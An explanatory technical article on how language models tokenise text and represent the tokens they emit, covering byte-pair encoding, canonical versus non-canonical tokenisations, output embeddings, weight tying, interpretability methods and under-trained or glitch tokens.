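# How language models represent the tokens they emit, including non-canonical tokenisations

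## What are tokens, and what makes a tokenisation canonical?

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes the probability of each possible next piece, called a token. Each token is an entry in a fixed list, the vocabulary, and the model handles it as a number, its token ID. Some tokens are whole words; others are fragments such as "ing", single letters or single bytes. A separate program, the tokeniser, splits text into tokens before the model processes it and turns the model's output tokens back into text.

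There is usually more than one way to split a text into tokens. In GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, the word "the" is a single token with the ID 1169. The vocabulary also contains "t" (83), "he" (258), "th" (400) and "e" (68), so "t" followed by "he", or "th" followed by "e", spells the same word. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses these examples to illustrate the difference between canonical and non-canonical tokenisations. The canonical tokenisation is the one the tokeniser returns, which for "the" is always 1169. The two pairs are non-canonical tokenisations, which are sequences from the same vocabulary that spell the same text but that the tokeniser never returns. Developers normally run the tokeniser over all their training text, so a model's pretraining data contain only canonical sequences.

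*Objective vs. Search* (2026) defines a tokeniser by its vocabulary and an encoding function that picks one token sequence, the canonical one, for each text. The encoding function is needed because a vocabulary can allow several sequences for the same text. With the vocabulary {a, aa, aaa}, for example, the string "aaa" could become one token, two tokens (a and aa, in either order), or three. In most current models, the encoding function comes from byte-pair encoding.

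### Byte-pair encoding

Byte-pair encoding (BPE) began in 1994 as a method for compressing files. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to language. Translation systems of the time typically had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words and could not translate or produce a word outside the list. Splitting rare words into smaller units removed that limit, because a system could spell out any word from parts in its vocabulary.

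The method has a learning phase and an encoding phase. In the learning phase, it splits a body of text into its smallest units, counts every pair of neighbouring units, and merges the most frequent pair into a new unit, which joins the vocabulary. It repeats the counting and merging until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer wants. Sennrich and colleagues used characters as the smallest units, but present-day tokenisers usually start from the 256 possible byte values, which guarantees that every text has at least one tokenisation.

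A tiny corpus shows the procedure. Suppose it contains "cat" five times, "at" three times and "ca" twice, with pairs counted only inside words.

| Corpus as currently cut | Pair counts | Merge learned |
|---|---|---|
| c a t (×5), a t (×3), c a (×2) | a+t: 8, c+a: 7 | at |
| c at (×5), at (×3), c a (×2) | c+at: 5, c+a: 2 | cat |
| cat (×5), at (×3), c a (×2) | c+a: 2 | ca |

The vocabulary is now {c, a, t, at, cat, ca}: three starting letters and one new token for each merge.

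To encode new text, the tokeniser splits it into its smallest units and applies the learned merges in the order it learned them. For "cat", it starts with c, a, t, merges a and t to get c, at, and then merges c and at to get [cat]. The merges also work on words that were not in the corpus. In Sennrich and colleagues' example, a tokeniser that learned from "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider" splits the unseen word "lower" into "low" and a word-final "er".

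The toy vocabulary allows four ways to write "cat" with valid tokens: [cat], [c, at], [ca, t] and [c, a, t]. Only [cat] is canonical, because of the order in which the algorithm learned its merges. If the algorithm had learned "ca" first, the encoder would start by joining c and a, and no merge would then attach the t. The canonical tokenisation would be [ca, t], even though the vocabulary would be the same.

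Calling a tokenisation canonical doesn't mean it is better than the alternatives. GPT-2's tokeniser splits "Thing" into "T" and "hing", even though "Th" and "ing" would make more linguistic sense. The canonical sequence isn't always the shortest either. Vieira and colleagues give the example of the made-up string "Thinging", which GPT-2's tokeniser splits into three tokens, "T", "hing" and "ing", although its vocabulary allows two, "Th" and "inging". Other encoding functions can produce different sequences. WordPiece, which is common in older models, scans from left to right and takes the longest token that fits at each point.

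In most BPE tokenisers, tokens do not cross word boundaries, and the space before a word usually belongs to that word's token. "cat" at the start of a line and " cat" in the middle of a sentence are therefore different strings with different tokens. Some developers also randomise tokenisation during training. BPE-dropout, for example, skips merges at random, so the model is trained on several tokenisations of the same word, including non-canonical ones. Most large models have not been trained this way.

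### Encoding, decoding and the round-trip test

The encoding function E maps a text to its canonical token sequence. The decoding function D maps a token sequence to text by joining the strings of its tokens. In the toy example, E("cat") = [cat], and D returns "cat" for all four sequences.

Encoding a text x with E and then decoding the result with D normally returns the original text, so D(E(x)) = x. *The Foundations of Tokenization* (2024) calls a tokeniser with this property exact and lists common operations that break it. For example, a tokeniser that lowercases its input, strips accents or normalises spaces maps different texts to the same tokens, so no decoder can recover which text was encoded.

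The opposite round trip starts from tokens, and here the guarantee fails even for an exact tokeniser. Decoding [ca, t] and encoding the result gives [cat], a different sequence. That failure supplies the definition. A token sequence z is canonical exactly when

z = E(D(z)).

Anyone with the tokeniser and the token IDs can run this test. The text alone is not enough, because different tokenisations can decode to the same text. A careful test has to compare bytes, because a token may contain only part of a character such as an emoji, which takes up several bytes. Vieira and colleagues warn that common software libraries silently replace or drop these incomplete characters when they decode.

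Canonicity is a property of token sequences, not of individual tokens. In GPT-2, "th" followed by "x" is canonical, but "th" followed by "e" is not. For BPE, Vieira and colleagues proved that a sequence is canonical if and only if every pair of neighbouring tokens is canonical on its own, assuming the vocabulary has no tokens that the encoder could never return. In the toy case, [c, a, t] fails at its first pair because E("ca") is [ca]. Every prefix of a canonical sequence is therefore canonical, so once a model generates a non-canonical pair, no later token can make the sequence canonical.

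### How many tokenisations a text has

A text of n characters has n − 1 gaps between characters, and a tokenisation either cuts or doesn't cut at each one, so there are at most 2^(n−1) tokenisations. Singh, Mody and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Optimization for Greedy Longest-match Tokenization*, derive the same total by adding up the ways to cut the text into each possible number of pieces. For the five letters of "table", there is one way to leave the word whole, four ways to cut it into two pieces, six ways into three, four ways into four and one way into five, for a total of 16, or 2^4.

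A string reaches the limit only when every fragment of it is in the vocabulary, as with "cat" above. Real vocabularies lack most long fragments, so the true count is lower, but it still grows exponentially with the string's length. For example, if a string repeats "cat" k times, no token in the toy vocabulary spans the join between one copy and the next. Each copy can therefore be tokenised independently in four ways, giving the whole string 4^k tokenisations. Ten copies, or thirty letters, have 1,048,576 tokenisations.

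One can count a text's tokenisations without listing them. The number of ways to reach each position in the text is the sum of the numbers for all earlier positions from which a single token leads there. In "cat", there is one way to reach the end of "c" and two ways to reach the end of "ca" (by "a" after "c", or by "ca" directly). There are four ways to reach the end of the word: two through "t", one through "at" and one through "cat". Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, store the possibilities in a diagram of these steps, in which every path from start to finish is one tokenisation. Under the vocabulary of Llama 2, a model from Meta, they count 52 tokenisations for the word "Tokens". This exceeds the limit of 2^5 = 32 for six letters, probably because Llama 2's tokeniser places a space marker before a word, which gives seven symbols and a limit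 of 2^6 = 64. For the abstract of their own paper, the count exceeds 10^267.

Each text has only one canonical token sequence, so the canonical share of all token sequences up to a given length shrinks exponentially as that length grows.

### From token ID to next-token probabilities

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that process a sequence of tokens through a stack of similar layers. The description below follows one token through such a network, using the notation from *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field.

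The model first looks up the token's ID in a table that has one row of numbers for each vocabulary entry. This row is the input embedding, a vector with hundreds or thousands of components. The lookup doesn't use the token's spelling. The model fetches one vector for [cat] and two different vectors for [c, at], and nothing in the input marks them as the same word. Any similarity between the two cases has to come from what training has put into the vectors and the later layers.

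The vector at each position then passes through the layers. Each layer adds two updates to it:

h′ = h + Attn(h), and then h_new = h′ + MLP(h′).

The vector after a given layer is the hidden state at that position, and the running sum is the residual stream. (This description omits layer normalisation, a rescaling step.) Attention moves information between positions. It computes a query, a key and a value from each hidden state. Multiplying the query at one position with the keys at the others gives weights that add up to one, and the position receives the weighted average of the values. In models that write text, a position can draw only on itself and on earlier positions. In [c, at], the position of "at" can therefore receive information from "c", but not the reverse. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a larger space, applies a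 nonlinear function and projects the result back. Researchers often find that it transforms features and retrieves stored facts.

After the last layer the model compares the hidden state with a second set of vectors, the output embeddings, one for each token in the vocabulary. The comparison is a dot product, and it gives each token v a score s_v. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

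p(v) = exp(s_v) / Σ_w exp(s_w),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential of a finite number is never zero, so in principle every token keeps some probability at every step. To write a text, the system picks a token from this distribution, appends its ID to the input and runs the model again.

A token thus has two vectors, one for when the model reads it and one for when the model may emit it. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-2 and Google's Gemma "tie" the two by using one table for both, whereas Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 keep separate tables.

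### Tools for looking inside a model

Researchers can use a few methods to examine hidden states and learn how a model treats a split word. Some methods only read a state, while others change it and record the effect on the output. It is important not to confuse these two kinds of evidence.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's hidden states. For example, it might take the state at "at" in [c, at] and predict whether the whole word names an animal. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply the state by one learned vector of weights and check whether the result passes a threshold. If such a probe does well on words it was not trained on, the property is linearly decodable from the state. However, *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a probe can also reach high accuracy by memorising which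 word is which. Researchers usually check for this with a control task, in which they give each word a random label and train the same kind of probe on those labels. If the probe learns the random labels almost as well as the real ones, its accuracy is weak evidence about the model.

The logit lens ranks tokens by comparing an intermediate layer's hidden state with the output embeddings, as if it were the final state. It needs no training. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 and found that GPT-2's intermediate rankings converge fairly steadily on the final answer. However, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) report in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that it fails to give plausible predictions for several other model families. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token in more than half of the layers is often the input token rather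 than a continuation. This happens because layers may encode the same information in different ways, so the output embeddings don't correctly decode an early state.

Their remedy, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer ℓ. Before the comparison, it replaces the state h with A_ℓh + b_ℓ, a linear map plus a constant. Training adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ to bring the resulting distribution as close as possible to the model's own final distribution. Because the target is the model's output and not an outside label, training does little to teach the lens facts that the model lacks. Its readings are less biased and predict the final output better at every model size that Belrose and colleagues tested.

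Both lenses rank only single vocabulary entries, so a word that is not one token in the vocabulary cannot appear in the ranking, however clearly the model represents it. The top token also does not reliably show what a state does. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) report in *PatchLens* that the logit lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third for a state from the middle of a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. When they copied that state into a prompt about the Colosseum, the model's answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris".

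This copying is called activation patching, and it takes three runs. The researcher runs the model on a source prompt and stores its hidden states, runs it on a slightly different target prompt, and then repeats the target run with one state replaced by its counterpart from the source. If the output moves towards the source's answer, the copied state was sufficient, in that context, to cause the change. The absence of an effect is harder to interpret, because the information may be at another position or layer or exist in several copies, and other components can compensate for the altered one. Barez and colleagues add that a positive result may identify just one of several mechanisms that together produce a behaviour. Split words are harder to patch because [cat] has one position and [c, at] has two, so the researcher has to decide which states correspond.

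The last method removes a direction from a hidden state. If w is a vector of length one along which a property varies, often the weight vector of a linear probe, the edited state is

h − (h·w)w,

which has no component left along w. The rest of the model then runs on the edited state. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced this as a test of use: it erased a word's part of speech from its representation and measured how the model's word predictions changed. If performance drops, the model probably relied on something in that direction, though not necessarily on the property the researcher had in mind, since one direction can carry several things. A comparison with random directions is therefore part of a sound experiment. If performance holds, the model may still have the property stored elsewhere, or in a form that a linear edit does not reach.

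There is experimental evidence that a model can contain information without using it. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained very small transformers on strings of nested brackets, where the correct closing bracket depends on the most recent one still open. A probe could read the depth of nesting from the hidden states, with a correlation of about 0.67 on the harder versions of the task, but removing the depth directions did not reduce accuracy on those versions. Blocking a single attention link, from the closing bracket to its partner, reduced accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link reduced it by 1.4 points. However, when the team intervened inside the attention computation, they found that depth helped form the link, so the finding that depth was unused applied to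 one place in the network, not all of it.

These models have two layers, but larger ones show the same gap. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) examines how models encode the category a concept belongs to. In two Llama models, the directions it found both revealed the category and steered the model's word predictions. In Qwen3 14B, they often revealed the category reasonably well but steered predictions very little. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, analysed a probe for true and false statements and found that the features best aligned with its weights need not be the ones that drive the model's behaviour, and that only an intervention could tell them apart.

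### Reading and writing are separate questions

Non-canonical tokenisation raises two questions, and evidence on one does not settle the other. The first is how well a model can read non-canonical input. For example, a model might receive [c, at] for a word that was always [cat] in training. The input then has different embeddings and an extra position, and the model must compute any correct response from the pieces. Many models do this well. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that one instruction-tuned model kept 93.4% of its benchmark performance when its prompts were tokenised randomly.

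The second concerns writing, where the model's output embeddings and softmax determine whether it emits "cat" or "c" followed by "at". A model that had fitted its training data perfectly would give every non-canonical sequence a probability of zero, but a softmax cannot produce exact zeros. Real models do emit such sequences, and in the samples that Geh and colleagues drew, they did so more often as the text grew longer. The probability that a model writes a given text is the sum of the probabilities of all the text's tokenisations, and the canonical one is usually by far the largest term. A model might process [c, at] perfectly as input but almost never emit it. It might also emit it occasionally and then process it slightly differently from [cat].

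## How does a model represent the tokens it can emit?

The score that decides whether a model emits token t, called its logit, is the inner product of the final hidden state h and the token's output embedding u_t:

s_t = h · u_t.

A toy model with three tokens and two-component vectors shows how softmax turns logits into probabilities. Suppose its final hidden state is h = (2, 1) at a point where the training text continues with "keyboard".

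| Token | Output embedding | Logit | Exponential of logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keyboard | (1, 1) | 2 + 1 = 3 | 20.09 | 0.73 |
| key | (1, 0) | 2 + 0 = 2 | 7.39 | 0.27 |
| the | (−1, 0) | −2 + 0 = −2 | 0.14 | 0.005 |

The exponentials add up to 27.61, and each token's probability is its exponential divided by that total. Even "the", whose vector points away from the hidden state, has a probability of about 1 in 200.

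This matrix does not record that "keyboard" and "key" followed by "board" spell the same text. If the model picks "key", the word "keyboard" appears only if the model picks "board" next. The 0.27 probability for "key" therefore covers every text that could start with that token, including sentences about door keys, and the output of one step does not show how much of it belongs to the split spelling.

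The ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their rows:

p(keyboard) / p(key) = exp(h · (u_keyboard − u_key)).

Here the difference is (0, 1), so the ratio is e, about 2.7, and the first component of h doesn't affect it. How much more probable the canonical token is than its own first piece therefore depends on how far the hidden state points along one such difference, and the earlier layers have to produce that alignment in each context.

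A token's logit depends on the length of its row as well as the row's direction. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) writes the logit as the length of h times the length of u_t times the cosine of the angle between them. If the row for "key" were (2, 0) instead of (1, 0), it would point in the same direction, but its logit would rise to 4 and overtake that of "keyboard". The length of h multiplies all logits equally, so doubling h would keep their order but raise the probability of "keyboard" to 0.88. Most current models rescale the hidden state to a standard length before this comparison, so in practice the hidden state's direction decides which tokens score well.

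### How training moves the output embeddings

Training adjusts the rows so that the correct next token becomes more probable. For the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the correct token's probability, one step of gradient descent with step size η changes each row as follows:

u_t ← u_t + η(y_t − p_t)h,

where y_t is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. In the toy case, "keyboard" moves towards h by 0.27ηh, "key" moves away by 0.27ηh, and "the" moves away by only 0.005ηh. With η = 0.1, the new logits are 3.14, 1.87 and −2.00, and the probability of "keyboard" rises from 0.73 to 0.78.

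Because the training text is canonical, training treats "key" as a wrong answer here, even though it is the start of the right word. A model can therefore learn to prefer canonical tokens without information about spelling. Training pushes against "key" in proportion to the probability the model gives it, so the pressure weakens as that probability falls and never drives it to zero.

Over a whole corpus these small pushes add up to a geometry. Yao and Xu (2025), in *Probability Signature*, derived its leading terms. Write e_s for the input embedding of token s and r_s for the token's frequency. Then, leaving out terms for the model's own predictions and higher-order effects,

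change in e_s ≈ r_s Σ P(s′ follows s) u_s′

change in u_s ≈ r_s Σ P(s′ precedes s) e_s′,

with the sums running over all tokens s′. Two tokens should therefore get similar input embeddings if similar tokens follow them, and similar output embeddings if similar tokens precede them.

To test this, Yao and Xu trained models with the architecture of Qwen2.5, an open model family from Alibaba, on subsets of the Pile, a public text collection. They compared the cosine similarities between tokens' embeddings with the cosine similarities between their neighbour statistics. The two measures agreed most closely for pairs of tokens with the most similar embeddings. In the released Qwen2.5-3B, which Alibaba trained on other data, statistics from a general sample of text reproduced the main blocks of similar tokens and the ordering of the digits from 0 to 9. The derivation leaves out attention, so it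 covers only the effect of immediate neighbours.

For split words it has a simple consequence. If "keyboard" is a single token, the pair "key", "board" never occurs in canonical text, so the neighbour statistics contain no example of the split. The rows for "keyboard" and "key" can still come to resemble each other, but only because similar words surround them, not because one string contains the other. (What embeddings nonetheless reveal about spelling is a separate matter.)

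Because of the factor r_s, rare tokens receive little of this signal. Lopardo and colleagues plotted the length of each embedding against the token's frequency in English text, for versions of OLMo-1B, a small open model, after 10,000 training steps. In versions with separate input and output tables, the input embeddings still had lengths of about 0.8 to 1.0, close to their initial values. The lengths of the output embeddings had already spread out, rising with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and then declining for the most common tokens.

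Miyashita used singular value decomposition to look for groups of tokens in the output matrix. This method finds the directions that account for most of a matrix's content and scores every token along each one. In GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, one direction groups words from technical specifications, such as "REQUIRED" and "VALID", and another groups numbers. In Google's Gemma-2-2B, the most compact group consists of English words printed with the long s, a letter form that went out of use around 1800. The average cosine similarity among the group's top twenty tokens is 0.88. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the most compact groups are Korean characters.

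Script, period and grammatical role evidently organise the output embeddings as much as meaning does, as we would expect if neighbouring tokens shape them. But the sign of a singular direction is arbitrary, so a list of the highest-scoring tokens shows only one of its two ends.

### Input and output embeddings compared

In several models with separate input and output tables, Guha (2026) found in *Representational Capacity* that a token's two vectors are largely orthogonal, with a cosine similarity near zero. Lopardo and colleagues got the same result for the untied version of OLMo-1B, where the similarity averaged 0.012. The average rose to 0.440 when they first rotated one table to fit the other as well as possible, and to 0.574 when they used an unrestricted linear map. The two tables therefore share a good deal of structure but express it in different coordinates, which is possible because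 the layers between them can transform one into the other.

Output embeddings appear to be more reproducible than input embeddings. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) took the same 20,000 tokens from models of different sizes within one family, computed the cosine similarity of every pair of tokens in each model, and correlated these similarities between models. In the larger Llama 3 models, which have separate input and output tables, the similarities correlated strongly across sizes for output embeddings but not for input embeddings. One plausible reason is that the training loss acts directly on the output embeddings, whereas many different input tables can work equally well if the layers above adapt to them.

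### What happens when one table does both jobs

A model with tied weights uses the same table to embed input tokens and to compute output logits. Lopardo and colleagues investigated which of these uses shapes the table. They compared two public training runs of OLMo-1B, one tied and one untied, which have the same core architecture but used different versions of the training data. This approximates the cleanest design, which would train one model twice, with and without tying. They also compared two other pairs of models that differ in more respects.

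Two separately trained models have no common coordinate system, so the team fitted a linear map from one model's table to the other's, then averaged the cosine similarity between each token's mapped vector and its counterpart. They also counted how many of a token's ten nearest neighbours the two tables share. They used only this second measure for the Qwen3 pair, whose vectors differ in length.

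| Tied model / untied model | Similarity to untied output table | Similarity to untied input table | Neighbours shared with output table | Neighbours shared with input table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B / OLMo-1B-0724 | 0.719 | 0.525 | 73.3% | 49.6% |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B / Pythia-2.8B | 0.637 | 0.507 | 40.8% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-4B / Qwen3-8B | – | – | 71.0% | 36.6% |

A linear map with millions of free parameters will fit even unrelated tables to some extent, so the difference between two similarity figures is more informative than their absolute size. The tied table is more similar to the output table in every comparison, though only slightly for the neighbours in the GPT-Neo pair. A tied table is therefore mostly an output table that the model also uses for input.

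The proposed cause is an imbalance in the training signal. At every step, the update rule above changes the output embedding of every token in the vocabulary. An input embedding receives a signal only when its token occurs in the text, and that signal passes back through all the layers first. In the untied OLMo-1B, the output embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.56 with their starting values after 20,000 steps, compared with 0.87 for the input embeddings. When Lopardo and colleagues trained a tied OLMo-1B and recorded the input and output signals separately, about 70% of the total came from the output side during the first 1,000 steps.

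They then multiplied the input-side signal by five in a new training run and, after 10,000 steps, compared the table with that of an ordinary tied run. Its similarity to the untied input table rose from 0.216 to 0.222, and its similarity to the untied output table fell from 0.384 to 0.369. Both shifts are in the predicted direction, which supports a causal role for the imbalance, but they are small and come from one run per setting. If the input side started with 30% of the signal, a fivefold increase should have given it roughly two-thirds, yet the table remained much closer to an output table. The relative size of the two signals is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

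Reading input from a table shaped by its use at the output may be a disadvantage. Using the tuned lens, Lopardo and colleagues found that predictions decoded at the input layer of the tied OLMo-1B differed from the model's final prediction by about 9.2 bits, compared with 7.0 bits in the untied version. They caution that later layers may make up for the difference. Their rebalanced model did no better overall on standard benchmarks and was slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

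The main reason to tie the two tables is to save parameters. The two tables make up 73.4% of the parameters of Pythia-70M but only 9.2% of those of Pythia-2.8B. Accordingly, Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters tie the tables, while those with 8 billion or more keep them separate.

Token vectors also tend to overlap more in tied models. Guha computed the cosine similarity between pairs of tokens in the input tables of dozens of models, and used the mean plus two standard deviations as a measure of typical overlap. The models fell into two groups, one below 0.1 and one above 0.2, and nearly all the models in the upper group were tied. The tied Qwen2.5-3B scores 0.210 and the untied Qwen3-30B-A3B scores 0.065, although both use vectors of 2,048 components. There are exceptions in both directions, such as the tied Gemma 2 27B at 0.090, so tying does not fully explain the split.

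Output embeddings can be very similar on average and still give tokens different probabilities, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between the embeddings. If all output embeddings contain the same component c, it adds h · c to every logit, and softmax cancels anything that all logits share. Adding (5, 5) to each row of the toy matrix, for example, would raise all three cosine similarities above 0.97 and all three logits by 15 without changing the probabilities. Guha's argument that embeddings with a high average similarity cannot serve as distinguishable directions therefore does not hold, at least for emitting tokens.

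### Under-trained tokens

Some vocabulary entries hardly appear in the model's training data. This is usually because developers build the tokeniser first, often from a smaller and different body of text, so a string frequent enough there to get its own token may almost never occur in the data used to train the model. Land and Bartolo (2024), who made the search for such tokens systematic in *Fishing for Magikarp*, traced several in the code model StarCoder2 to single documents. One document, a source file of word-game solutions sorted by dialect, gave the vocabulary a token for "Ostschwizertütsch", an eastern Swiss form of German.

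Byte-pair encoding is a second source of rare tokens, because it keeps the intermediate results of its merges in the vocabulary. For example, GPT-2's vocabulary contains " TheNitrome", a step towards the token for the username " TheNitromeFan". When the full name occurs, the encoder uses the longer token, so the shorter one almost never appears in encoded text.

Comparisons between models that use the same tokeniser support the first explanation. GPT-NeoX 20B was trained on the same dataset as its tokeniser, and Land and Bartolo confirmed only 10 under-trained tokens in it. OLMo 7B uses that tokeniser with different training data and has more than 170. GPT-J 6B uses GPT-2's tokeniser and has 200, while two versions of GPT-2 have 49 and 67. The best-known example, " SolidGoldMagikarp", is confirmed as under-trained in GPT-J but not in GPT-2. Whether a token is under-trained therefore depends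 on the model and its training data, not only on the vocabulary.

The choice of entries for the last part of the vocabulary also affects token embeddings. *MUTANT* (2025), a study of multilingual tokeniser design, compared two tokenisers that shared the first 90% of their entries. One filled the rest with ordinary word pieces and the other with multi-word units. In tied models of about one billion parameters, the tokeniser with multi-word units produced far fewer tokens whose embeddings resembled those of dummy tokens that never occurred in training.

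Other tokens never occur in encoded text because the encoder cannot return them. Land and Bartolo found these by applying the round-trip test to single tokens. Cohere's Command R models have more than 1,400 emoji tokens that fail this test. If a model emitted one of them, that token alone would make the sequence non-canonical.

### Finding them from the weights

The update rule predicts what an untrained token looks like. Such a token is never the correct answer, so y_t is always 0 and every update to its output embedding is −ηp_t h. These updates add up to a drift away from the average hidden state, and the drift is much the same for all untrained tokens. Land and Bartolo therefore start from tokens that are certain to be unused, such as reserved placeholders, and average their output embeddings into a reference vector u_ref. They then rank the rest of the vocabulary by cosine distance from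 it:

C_t = 1 − (u_t · u_ref) / (‖u_t‖ ‖u_ref‖).

A token at a small distance is a suspect. A model may also use the shared direction to keep these tokens out of its output, since a hidden state with a constant component in the opposite direction gives all of them very negative logits at once. By contrast, a model has to suppress "key" in favour of "keyboard" in some contexts and produce it in others.

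In models with separate input and output embedding tables, an unusually short input embedding is a simpler sign that a token went unused in training, and checking for it requires no reference vector. If a token never appears in the input, the loss never updates its input embedding. Many developers also apply weight decay, which shrinks parameters slightly at each step. At a rate of 0.003% per step, for example, an embedding that receives no other updates keeps only about 5% of its length after 100,000 steps.

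The ranking only produces candidates. To test them, Land and Bartolo took the most suspicious 2% of each model's vocabulary and prompted the model with repetitive text that would make an ordinary token very likely to come next. They counted a token as confirmed if its probability stayed below 1% on all the prompts. In the models they tested, confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary.

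Because OLMo's training data is public, Land and Bartolo could compare their indicators with the number of times each token occurred in training. The two correlated strongly, for common as well as rare tokens. When they ran the prompts on almost the entire vocabulary, 191 tokens met the criterion. Of these, 175 were in the 2% of tokens that the indicators ranked most suspect, so prompting only that 2% would have missed 16.

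The prompts measure how readily a model emits a token, but a model can be well trained to read a token that it never emits. For example, the embeddings of the start-of-text marker in AI21's Jamba model show clear signs of training, but the model never gave the marker a probability above about 1 in 100 million. This is presumably because the marker always begins the input, so the model never has to predict it.

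### Glitch tokens in current models

Because developers reuse vocabularies in later models, the weights of an open model can give hints about closed ones. According to the model card for OpenAI's *gpt-oss*, its tokeniser has 201,088 tokens and extends the one used for GPT-4o and o4-mini. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (Finke, 2025) identifies about 936 tokens in the open model whose embeddings have very small norms, and attributes this to weight decay on unused entries. It also reports that GPT-5, when asked to repeat one string from this vocabulary, answered with an unrelated word in Malayalam.

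Readers of the article objected that embedding length reflects several factors and that the argument assumes separate input and output embedding tables and weight decay on the embeddings. Land and Bartolo's work supports this objection. They found that the first version of OLMo used no weight decay, so the test for short embeddings did not work and they had to rely on the output embeddings. GPT-J and GPT-2 also have different under-trained tokens, even though they share a tokeniser.

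Miyashita's analysis of GPT-OSS-120B used the output matrix instead and, without running the model, recovered a Chinese token already notorious among users. This suggests that the weights carry the information, but one known token isn't enough to estimate how many such tokens the method finds or how often it raises false alarms.

*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent survey, tested ten models, including Qwen3.8-27B and two Gemma 4 models, by asking each to repeat, spell and count the characters of every token in its vocabulary. A token counts as a glitch token if the model fails any of the three tasks. By that definition, glitch tokens make up from 11.9% of the vocabulary in Qwen3.8-27B to 19.5% in Mistral-7B. If only the repetition task is counted, which is the closest of the three to Land and Bartolo's test, the range is 6.8% to 9.6%.

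Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 under-trained tokens in Llama 3 8B, while Tang and colleagues count 11,733 repetition failures in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size. The counts differ partly because the tests differ. Land and Bartolo counted a token only if its probability stayed below 1% on every prompt, whereas Tang and colleagues count a failure whenever a single answer does not match the string byte for byte. A model can fail the second test on a token it has seen fairly often, so the higher count does not mean that under-trained tokens have become more common. Llama 3.1 70B has the same tokeniser but fails on 10,049 tokens, so the model's capability also affects the count.

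Some of the evidence for current systems is also misclassified. Tang and colleagues cite *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (Hruss, 2026) as a case of glitch tokens in Claude Opus 5, but the post describes odd replies to the prompt "see the below" with nothing after it. Hruss explains them as the model filling in the missing text, which doesn't involve a faulty vocabulary entry.

The part of Tang and colleagues' study most informative about non-canonical tokenisation is their repair method, which leaves the model unchanged and replaces the glitch token in the input with other tokens that spell the same string. In one example, a model that receives "fortawesome" as a single token describes a fort-building game, but it correctly describes an icon library when the same text is split into different tokens. The model had the relevant knowledge but could not access it from the single token.

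The repair rate depends heavily on the choice of pieces. Always undoing the last merge that built the token repaired only 38% to 44% of glitch tokens in three models. Searching the vocabulary for the alternative that worked best for each token repaired 85% to 89% in the same models and 85.1% on average across all ten. About 5% of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B have no alternative made of normal tokens, so the method cannot repair them.

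Removing merges from the tokeniser to eliminate glitch tokens did more harm than good. In Qwen3.8-27B, "rastructure" is a glitch token, but the tokeniser also uses it to build "Infrastructure", a normal token. Removing the merge that forms "rastructure" split "Infrastructure" into three tokens, and the model then failed on it. Across the vocabulary, the share of glitch tokens rose from 11.9% to 12.7%.

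The search selected its replacements using the same three kinds of task that measured the result, though with different wording, so 85% is probably too high for ordinary use. On question answering, copying and code completion with glitch tokens in the input, average accuracy in five models rose from 45.2% to 67.8%. This shows that well-trained pieces can often replace a badly trained token in the input. The effect on output is less clear, because the repetition task compares bytes and not token IDs. A repaired model that repeats "fortawesome" correctly may have emitted the original token or spelled the string from its pieces.

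## How does a word the model is about to write become tokens?

A word that takes several tokens has no row of its own in the output table, so a model has to write it one token at a time. Several research groups propose that the middle layers work on states that represent words or concepts, and that the last few layers turn such a state into a high score for one next token. For a word of several tokens, that is only the first token.

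### A word that needs three tokens

Suppose a vocabulary has no token for "marzipan", and the word's canonical tokenisation is " mar", "zip", "an". The prompt is "The almond paste on the cake is called", and the probabilities below are invented.

| Step | Most probable next tokens | Token emitted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | " mar" 0.60, " frang" 0.25 | " mar" |
| 2 | "zip" 0.95, "mal" 0.03 | "zip" |
| 3 | "an" 0.99 | "an" |

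The probability of "marzipan" in these three pieces is 0.60 × 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.56.

At step 1, the model has to choose between "marzipan" and "frangipane", another almond filling, because they start with different tokens. It can choose between "marzipan" and "marmalade" later, since both start with " mar". The final hidden state only has to point towards the row for " mar", and the scores for "zip" and "an" don't matter yet.

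Once the model has emitted " mar", it can no longer write "frangipane". It is also unlikely to write some words that start with "mar". If " marble" is a single token, for example, a well-trained model gives "ble" a very low probability at step 2, even in a sentence about stone, because canonical text never splits the word that way.

The model could produce "zip" in two ways. It may already have represented "marzipan" when it chose " mar", so that attention can retrieve the word from that earlier position. Or it may work out the word again from "almond paste" and the new token " mar". The text is the same either way, so only experiments on the hidden states can distinguish the two.

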